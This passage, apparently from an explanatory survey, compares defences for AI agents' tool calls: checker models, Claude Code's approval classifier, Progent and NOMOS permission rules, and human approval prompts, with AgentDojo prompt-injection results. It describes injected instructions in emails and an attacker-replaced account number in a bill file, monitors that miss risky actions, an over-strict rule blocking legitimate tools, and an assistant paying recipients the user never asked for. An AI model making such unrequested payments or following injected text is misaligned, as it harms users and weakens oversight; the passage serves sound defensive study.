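- Fidelity: the records remain a valid description of the world while the system acts.
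- Adequacy: if the records are valid and meet the contract's clauses, the world is safe in the sense the parties intended.

Under these assumptions, the contract's protection holds at every moment, even if the agent is malicious. Fidelity fails if a payment service charges a fee that the records do not include. Adequacy fails if a travel contract requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates to match, because every call could then carry a valid proof even though the resulting trip is useless.

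The bank could instead use a second model to check whether the transfer matches the request. The system can then guarantee only that the second model accepted the call. PC2 handles some judgements this way, such as whether a hotel suits a family. The parties agree on a model and a prompt in advance, and the model's answer counts as true under the contract.

If the second model receives the same information in both situations, it cannot tell the two Annas apart either. More information can make it right more often, but Yin warns that a second language model is not independent evidence, because its errors can have the same causes as the first model's. Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, has a mode in which a classifier decides which actions may run without the user's approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's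 intent is ambiguous or the model lacks context.

### Permission rules over tool calls

A program between the model and the tools can check each call just before it runs. Unlike a grammar fixed in advance, it can use the results of earlier calls. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) blocks every call that is not allowed by a set of rules about tool names and arguments. A language model writes the rules for each task and revises them as the assistant learns more. A solver checks whether each revision would allow any new calls, and if it would, the revision needs approval. In tests on AgentDojo, 6% of revisions needed approval. An instruction hidden in an email therefore cannot extend the assistant's permissions unnoticed. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

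*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) derives fixed rules from an organisation's written policy. A language model proposes the rules, and an ordinary program checks them for faults. One proposed rule required users to be authenticated before any tool call, which also blocked the two tools that authenticate them. The tests simulated customer service and counted calls that change something, such as a booking. The share of these calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for an airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for a shop. The airline assistant also made only 116 such calls instead of 353, but it completed tasks more consistently over repeated attempts.

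Yu and colleagues also compared the two systems on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using the same 26-billion-parameter model:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent, with automatically written rules | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

With only 16 tasks, the difference between Progent and NOMOS in the last column is not statistically significant.

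In one task, the user asks the assistant to pay a bill stored in a file. The account number appears only in that file, where an attacker can replace it. Progent's rules came from the request, which does not name an account, so some of the attacks succeeded. NOMOS allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before. This stopped the attacks but also blocked payment of the genuine bill. In 8 of 288 attacked runs across the banking tasks, the assistant made the payment that the attacker had requested, but sent it to one of the user's earlier recipients. The policy allows such payments, although the user had not asked for them.

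### Confirmation by a person

For rule 5, the bank can get the missing information by asking the customer whether she means her sister or her landlord. Her answer differs between the two situations, so a check can now tell them apart. The question should show the recipient and amount from the call that the program is about to execute, not from the model's description of it.

People often approve harmful actions when the approval prompt shows too little information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 80 volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 actions. In one scenario, the user has allowed an assistant to send an auditor only summary totals. The assistant asks to send report.csv, which an earlier step has filled with raw invoice data. The tool and the recipient are permitted, so nothing in the request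 itself looks wrong.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's restrictions and a log of all steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

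The study was too small to show that stating the consequence works better than the log. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions.

Approving frequent prompts also becomes a habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not show carelessness. But in a controlled study, 1,053 paid testers caught a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time, compared with 89% for the classifier. A classifier can be better than a person at recognising dangerous commands, but it still does not establish which Anna the customer means.

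To answer some prompts, people have to judge what a program will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

An approval can also become outdated while the person is deciding. In one of Peng and Wu's tests, competing transfers used up the budget during the wait. Checking again before execution prevented overspending but invalidated every pending approval, while reserving the money during the wait preserved them all.

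Bhatia and Neuman argue that the confidence a system needs before it acts should depend mainly on whether the action can be undone. In their example, an assistant pays a deposit on a flat, and the letting agency's agent then demands the user's complete bank history. A security monitor correctly stops the process, but the user loses the deposit. They propose that permission for an action include a way to reverse the action or compensate for it. The bank, for example, could delay transfers to new recipients for an hour so that the customer can cancel them.
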